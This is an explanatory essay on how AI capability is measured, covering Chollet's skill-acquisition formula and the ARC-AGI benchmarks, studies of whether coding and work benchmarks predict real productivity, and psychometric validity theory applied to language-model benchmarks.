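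Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The system that needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to reach a given level of skill is the more intelligent one. The full formula includes weights for the importance of each task and for the different ways it might be taught. Without them, it is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of *G* / (*P* + *E*)

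*G*, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution the training examples do not provide. *P*, the priors, is how much of the solution the system had before it started. *E* is the relevant new information it received while learning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two players reach the same strength and both have a *G* of 0.6. A beginner who started with almost nothing might have a *P* of 0.1 and an *E* of 0.5, which gives 0.6/0.6, or 1. An engine that got most of its knowledge from programmers might have a *P* of 0.9 and an *E* of 0.3, which gives 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. Enormous amounts of practice lower the result by increasing *E* and, if the practice covers nearly every situation that will come up, by also pushing *G* towards zero.

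Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them by the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. The person doing the measuring also chooses which tasks to average over. The formula is more useful as a guide to what a test should control, namely what the system knew beforehand and how much it has practised. It is less relevant to some purposes. A company that needs its software repaired has little reason to care how a model learned to repair it, as long as future repairs are similar to current ones.

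### A puzzle with a new rule each time

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one grid before a change and one after. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The table gives an invented example in which numbers stand for colours, with 0 for an empty black square and 5 for grey.

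| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 6 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 0 5 0 | 0 5 0 | 5 0 0 |

Coloured squares fall until they land on the floor or on a grey square. In the answer, the 4 therefore lands in the middle row, on top of the 5, and the 6 falls to the bottom right corner. Neither example had two falling squares, but most people would not hesitate over this.

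The puzzles are meant to require only very basic ideas, such as objects, counting and contact, which keeps *P* low and similar for everyone. Each has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others hidden. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the hidden part of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. Some people can therefore solve each puzzle, but a typical person would not solve them all.

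### From 3% to 95.8%

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treats this as evidence that AI with human-level general abilities was not close. That December, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%.

The foundation had already released a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no rules or stated goal, and has to learn by playing what the squares represent, how to move them and what counts as winning. The score depends on success and on efficiency, which is measured by comparing the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline.

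At launch, the best model scored 0.51% on the hidden games, partly because the scoring was strict. According to a Hacker News comment on the original rules, the score is squared, so a player who takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%, not 10%. The comment also says that the baseline was the second-best human result, whereas the foundation's account from September uses the median of the people who completed the level. If the foundation relaxed the rule in between, the change explains some of the later rise in scores. It is unlikely to explain most of the rise, since by OpenAI's own account GPT-5.5 could barely play the games.

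The figures in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The last two columns are for the same games with different software around the model.

| Model | Released | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
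| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

### One model with two scores

The two columns for ARC-AGI-3 stem from a complaint by OpenAI. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reported that the official setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew too long, the setup also deleted the oldest part.

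OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material before its context window filled up. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison between models fair.

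The foundation has published both kinds of score since September. The adapted setup is the fairer comparison with people, because neither of OpenAI's settings contains any information about the games and the people who set the human baseline could remember their own plans. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, and it also tests a model's useful ability to decide what is worth writing down.

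Other setups give the model more help. Zeng and colleagues' software has a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, up from 13% with the official setup. Forming a model of an unfamiliar game is one of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test, and the software supplied both the instruction to do this and the method. The result is still impressive, because GPT-5.6 Sol had to discover the rules itself, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol would do alone.

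The easiest mistake to make with these figures is to compare scores from different setups. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on its 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The gap between that score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% reflects both a better model and a better setup. With the standard setup for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The 99.9% was also the best of six runs at different levels of reasoning effort, though this made little difference because the six averaged 98.3%.

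One odd result from the foundation suggests how much the standard setup affects play. With the adapted setup, Astra scored slightly more with low reasoning effort than with none (98.0% against 96.7%), but with the standard setup it scored about half as much (17.5% against 35.2%). Perhaps a model that reasons privately loses more when the setup discards that reasoning.

### Whether ARC has gone the way of chess

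On one reading of these scores, developers have beaten ARC as they beat chess, with a method that doesn't require general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 provides direct evidence that such a method exists. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar score a year earlier, though on different puzzles. A network that small can hardly have broad abilities. The competition's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from a winning score of 24% the year before.

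High scores on ARC-AGI-2 also didn't carry over to the new games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games, and a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. A person who solved nine out of ten ARC puzzles would probably make some progress in a simple game. The standard setup explains some of the gap, but even with OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well under 50% on the public games.

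Models have clearly had some practice with ARC material. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's own analysis, says that models correctly used ARC's numbering of the colours without being told it. They could have learned it from the practice puzzles, which are public and which developers are free to train on or imitate, so this doesn't show that they had seen the hidden ones. In a remark quoted in a Hacker News discussion, Chollet recalls predicting that a leading model would master the ARC-AGI-3 games in about a year, depending on "how much it gets explicitly targeted", but it took about six months.

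The other reading is that general models did acquire the ability to learn unfamiliar games. Several facts fit this reading better than the comparison with chess. The engines that mastered chess were built only for chess, whereas Astra and its rivals also write software and prove theorems. Three companies' models passed 97% with adapted setups within about two months of one another. Astra also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard setup, where neither had special software.

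Astra's notes are even better evidence. In the standard setup, a model chooses what to carry forward, and Astra invented a compact notation for each game that recorded the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the order of its planned moves. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to play largely from its notes, so if it plays well, the notes are probably part of the reason. A language model's remarks about king safety, by contrast, may not influence its chess move. With the adapted setup, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, whereas blind trial and error would take far more.

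In Chollet's formula, counting actions measures only one part of *E*, the experience a model needed during the game. It leaves out any practice on similar games during training, and for a language model *P* could be very large. A model that had trained on 100,000 small grid games might recognise most of the rules in a new one after a few moves. It would look like a fast learner, much as a chess master appears to have an excellent memory until asked to recall pieces placed at random.

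In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its ability is. The foundation itself doesn't regard the score as proof of AGI and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

New games that make the same demands but look different could settle much of this. A model that had learned the style of ARC-AGI-3 should do much worse on a game without a coloured grid, while one that had learned how to explore should do nearly as well. One small piece of evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, OpenAI picked the example, and the first Slay the Spire was popular enough for the model to have read a lot about it.

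The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, may help less than expected. Faisal says it is due in early 2027 and will require new ideas. A low score could therefore mean that models are bad at inventing things, even if they are as good at learning games as ARC-AGI-3 suggests.

A developer could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one practises on grid games. If both did well on the hidden games, the ability must have come from something more general than that practice. If only the practised copy did well, ARC-AGI-3 would have much the same flaw as chess. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the gains on the standard setup and the notes make it likely that today's models have learned something wider than a set of ARC tricks. How large an achievement that is depends on how much the models practised, which only their developers know.

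## Whether benchmark scores predict performance on real work

The puzzles in an intelligence test are hardly more useful in themselves than chess, but psychologists accepted the tests as measures of something general largely because the scores predict how people do elsewhere, especially at school and work. Binet designed his test to identify children who would need extra help in class. A century later, Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between general intelligence at 11 and overall results in national exams at 16. No comparable evidence links chess ratings to success at anything except chess.

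### Intelligence tests and jobs

Predictions about jobs are weaker, and psychologists disagree about how much weaker. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 summary of hiring research put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. If ability and performance both follow bell curves, an employer who picks the higher scorer of two random applicants will get the better worker about 67% of the time under the older estimate and 60% under the newer one.

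The dispute is mainly about how much to correct for range restriction, which arises because employers can measure job performance only among the people they hired. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much. A large correction makes sense when an employer tests applicants and hires the top scorers. But most of the studies tested people already in the job, whom employers had usually chosen in some other way.

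Suppose an employer hires the half of applicants who interview best, and interview results correlate at 0.3 with test scores. The spread of test scores will be only about 3% narrower among the new employees than among the applicants, and correcting for this raises a correlation of 0.31 between test scores and job performance to 0.32. If a researcher wrongly assumes that the spread was 50% wider among applicants than among employees, the same correction raises it to 0.44.

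Other personnel psychologists reply that range restriction also affects studies of existing employees, and that the new estimate ignores differences in job complexity. The true figure may therefore be above 0.31. But both sides are arguing about hundreds of studies that compared test scores with an outcome outside the test.

Researchers have very little evidence about whether AI benchmark scores predict performance on real work. One test would be to give many models the same real job and see whether those with higher benchmark scores did it better. Most researchers have instead compared people who use AI with people who don't, usually in programming.

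### Developers with and without AI

According to METR (2026), the best models in early 2025 could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that OpenAI has since stopped using. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models save programmers time. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. A simulated coin flip decided whether they were allowed to use AI on each task. When they were, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

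Beforehand, the developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%. Economics experts predicted 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks instead took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still thought AI had shortened them by 20%.

The benchmark scores may still have been accurate despite this result. These developers were unusually hard to help because they already knew their projects well. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for new code. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. They could ignore the AI when they expected it to be useless, so the slowdown depended partly on their poor judgement of when it would help. The trial measured how well developers and models worked together, which a benchmark score for the model alone doesn't measure.

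Models have improved greatly since then, and METR has had trouble repeating the measurement. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time. As developers come to depend on AI, a fair comparison group gets harder to find.

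Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. March 2025 was in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the people were different and value is not the same as speed, but the developers in that trial thought they were faster than they were. METR's staff, who presumably had the trial in mind, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

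### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A benchmark that runs automatic tests may also score models too high. In an open-source project, maintainers decide which changes to merge into the main code. METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by five models and 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

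The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke existing code or failed to fix the fault.

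The 68% is based on only 47 human repairs, so it could easily be wrong by 13 points in either direction. The adjusted score for the model with 34% accepted could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. Without the adjustment, the gap is wider, at 35 points, so the tests do seem to pass too many repairs, though it's hard to say how many.

The models lost different shares of their scores, so benchmark users can't correct for the loss by discounting every score by the same proportion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-5 passed on 61, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

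The comparison puts the models at one disadvantage, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the marking criteria, which programs and language models apply. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score based on all the criteria.

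One task is to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would not detect the difference. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8 failed the task.

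Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks than version 1.1. Their model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The table shows how six models scored on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
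| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. A change that passes every blocker can still lose marks for quality, so the score is not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. The share that passed every blocker must have been at least 49.1% and was probably higher.

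Five of the six models kept the same order on the harder version, and their two sets of scores correlate at 0.99. SWE-2, which Cognition trained itself, fell from third place to last. Based on the pattern in the other five, its old score would have predicted a new score of about 34%. SWE-2 may simply be weak at larger tasks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that it also scored only 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, compared with 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

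The same announcement gives seven models' scores on FrontierCode 1.1 and another coding benchmark, DeepSWE. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.73, but this falls to 0.45 without SWE-1.7, which came last on both. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was second on FrontierCode and second to last on DeepSWE. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a company choosing among the leading models could easily pick the wrong one by relying on a single coding benchmark.

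### More code and more software

Even code that a maintainer accepts may not do much for a company or its customers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Over the year to April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from an average of about 21 a month to 44, while the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly.

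Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target for pull requests, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. It is less clear how much of the increase in pull requests was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for company-wide changes each month, and their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods underestimate an effect that grows as developers use AI more.

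The steady rate of reversals suggests that the extra code did not cause a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring partly because the rate held steady while people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. But a reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change, so the rate would not reflect code that works today but will be hard to modify next year.

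The gains also varied within the company. Developers' output rose by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where chance could explain the increase. This may partly explain why METR's first trial, which used mature projects, found no benefit. The same model can evidently save a lot of time in one project and very little in another, so a benchmark score alone could not predict both results.

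In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared people who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

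Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code could not make up for missing human effort at all. A simplified version with one human stage and equal weights shows the effect:

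output = (½ × *C*^(-3) + ½ × *H*^(-3))^(-1/3)

*C* is the amount of coding and *H* is the human effort at the later stage. Both equal 1 before AI arrives. The exponent of -3 is (0.25 - 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If coding rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, *C* is 2.8 and output is 1.24, an increase of 24%. If AI could write unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%. In a process like this, the number of releases would be almost the same with a good coding model as with a perfect one.

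More releases don't guarantee more use, either. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of apps in the three months after release had not risen in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. In either case, we would learn little about how well the models write code.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to extra output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output of online code by only 3.6%. Presumably people would have written much of the AI-written code themselves.

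A more direct check on benchmarks is to see whether output jumps when a higher-scoring model is released. In a study of three Claude releases by He and colleagues, an invented release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so any date would have looked like the start of an improvement. Demirer and colleagues did find that gains followed the timing of major model launches. This is some evidence that better models help, but it doesn't show that the size of a gain matches the rise in benchmark scores.

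### Benchmarks built from paid work

Another approach is to test models on work tasks without colleagues or customers to affect the result. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 38.8%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

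GPT-5 was ahead of Opus 4.1 on many general benchmarks, so those scores would have predicted the wrong winner. OpenAI found that Opus 4.1 did particularly well on presentation, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An employer who cared mostly about accuracy might have preferred GPT-5's work, even though Opus 4.1 won overall.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, animation and video games. The best AI system, Manus, produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. GDPval scores are much higher, partly because the freelance projects had taken people about 29 hours on average, compared with roughly seven for a GDPval task, and many required video or 3D models.

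All these results predate the models of 2026, which would very likely do better. The first Remote Labor Index scores were also too low to rank models reliably. A score of 2.5% is six projects out of 240, and the weakest system completed two. With so few successes, a correlation between these scores and general benchmark scores would mostly reflect chance.

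## How to establish that a benchmark measures what it claims

Researchers have little evidence that benchmark scores predict performance on real work, and getting it for a new benchmark may take years. But other kinds of evidence can show what a test measures. Psychologists have debated these other kinds since the 1950s, when they had many tests for traits such as anxiety and intelligence but no agreed standard to check the tests against.

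### Theories of validity

An employer can justify a hiring test by showing that its scores correlate with later job performance, and a teacher can justify a spelling test by showing that it fairly samples the words pupils should know. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with traits that no single outcome or list of tasks fully defines. It argues that the test maker has to state how such a trait should relate to other things and then check those predictions. The paper calls the whole set of expected relations a nomological network.

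"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an example in which students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45) and with an established anxiety test (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety is therefore the better explanation, because scores on a test of ambition should correlate with career aims.

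Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough limits on the share of the variance in test scores that reflects the construct. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the variance comes from something else, and creativity accounts for at most 84% (leaving random error aside). If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at a puzzle that demands creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%.

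A test maker can blame one failed prediction on a bad comparison test or a faulty theory, but Cronbach and Meehl thought that someone whose predictions kept failing had to give up the claim that the test measures what it is meant to. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

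Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that a test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it. In one study they cite, researchers used an activity wheel to measure hunger and thirst in laboratory animals. The hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each agreed with a repeat of the same test. But the wheel's hunger scores correlated at only 0.48 with hunger scores from a different apparatus. The wheel scores seem to have depended a good deal on how much each animal liked to run.

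Campbell and Fiske wanted two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that different ways of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant evidence shows that tests of different traits do not agree too closely. A social intelligence test examined in the 1930s lacked both. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness. These results provided no evidence of a separate social ability.

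In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) treated all this evidence as part of a single concept of validity. He held that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. An interpretation can fail because the test covers too little of the construct, or because something irrelevant affects the scores. A history exam written in difficult English gives poor readers scores that are too low, and a sight-reading exam gives too high a score to a musician who already knows the piece. Contamination likewise inflates the score of a language model that has memorised the answers.

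Messick also counted the consequences of testing as evidence. If the history exam keeps poor readers out of university, the harm comes from a fault in the test. If an accurate test reveals a real difference and people use the result badly, he regarded the harm as a problem of social policy. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, agrees that researchers should validate a test for particular uses. But she thinks Messick's earlier table of the aspects of validity was a mistake, because it led people to separate aspects that belong together.

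*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation alone is not enough, since bathroom scales do not measure height even though tall people tend to weigh more.

Taken literally, this definition counts some very poor tests as valid. If general ability exists and helps people even slightly at chess, a chess rating is a valid test of it. Anyone who uses the definition therefore also needs to estimate how large the effect is. But the definition is a better guide than the alternatives when a test used on people is applied to machines, or when a test used on one kind of machine is applied to another, because correlations found in the first group are only reliable in the second if the same cause is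 at work.

### A small table of abilities and formats

To illustrate Campbell and Fiske's method, suppose researchers give 100 language models four benchmarks, two for reasoning and two for knowledge. In each pair, one benchmark uses multiple-choice questions and the other uses written answers that another language model grades. The table gives invented correlations between the scores.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written |
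| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.75 | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Campbell and Fiske would first check that benchmarks for the same ability agree, and both pairs do, with correlations of 0.50. These correlations should also be higher than those between benchmarks that share neither ability nor format, and they are, but only by 0.10. Another important check is that two benchmarks for the same ability should agree more closely than two that share only a format. The benchmarks fail this check, because those that share only a format correlate at 0.75. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the correlations between abilities to follow the same pattern in every format, but checking that requires at least three abilities.

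If we assume that a score is the sum of independent parts, the table also shows how much each part matters. Benchmarks that share neither an ability nor a format still correlate at 0.40, so a general part accounts for 40% of the variance. Sharing an ability adds 0.10 to the correlation, and sharing a format adds 0.35. The variance in a "reasoning" score would therefore be 40% general, 35% due to format and only 10% specific to reasoning, with the remaining 15% due to chance and the quirks of each benchmark.

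A researcher who published only the correlation of 0.50 between the two reasoning benchmarks could present it as proof that both measure reasoning. Another who used only multiple-choice questions would find a correlation of 0.75 between reasoning and knowledge and might conclude that they are nearly the same ability.

### What happened with 56 real benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, the study grouped the rest by what each is supposed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched one another.

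They found much the same in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they checked whether a separate ability for each one predicted the models' answers better than a single shared ability. They scored these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect real differences, since the improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they answer harmless ones.

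This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models. The openly available models in the sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general effect of size. Reasoning and knowledge might be easier to tell apart among models of similar size.

In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared purpose did. When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model grades the benchmark, a shared purpose no longer predicted agreement at all. But these benchmarks were not designed to test every ability in every format, so the effects of format and purpose are hard to separate completely.

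The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias, so a company could improve its model's reasoning and appear to have made it fairer. Messick wanted test makers to consider this kind of consequence.

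### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark makers collect evidence of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced a benchmark for language models. For the review, 29 experts examined how each article defined its construct, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

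| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of articles |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that is widely agreed | 41% |
| Chose at least some tasks to cover a defined range | 55.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used only tasks that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
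| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

These figures are approximate. When two reviewers examined the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 53.4% is also generous, because it includes articles that only argued that their questions resembled what users want. The review left out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, including several of the best-known current ones.

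The lack of statistics is easy to fix and can change conclusions. Suppose one model gets 70% of 500 questions right and another gets 73%. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 500) = 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. Both models usually answer the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Suppose they differ on 75 questions, and the better model is right on 45 of them. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about one time in ten.

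Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for anyone who builds a benchmark:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, including what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that, and check whether instructions or answer formats affect the scores.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Explain the limitations of any questions taken from older tests.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions back.
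6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

A sample of tasks can mislead. For example, people who write mathematics exams that forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on such an exam and still fail at similar problems with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also apply their advice to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote new questions, had people check them and compared models over several runs. They did not analyse the models' errors or keep any questions secret. Models score noticeably lower on similar new questions, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that its makers needed a clearer argument for also treating it as a test of logical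 reasoning.

### Frameworks for AI

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues already argued in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, that benchmark makers often define the abilities they want to measure too vaguely.

Several recent frameworks try to show where a benchmark goes wrong. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes one by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, which distinguishes everything people might mean by a word such as "reasoning", the definition a researcher chooses, the test and the scores. A benchmark can have excellent questions for a definition that few of its users would accept. A benchmark may also be valid even though nobody has shown that it is, and researchers can test whether it is. *The Benchmark Trap* therefore goes too far when it calls many benchmarks largely useless because nobody has shown them to be valid.

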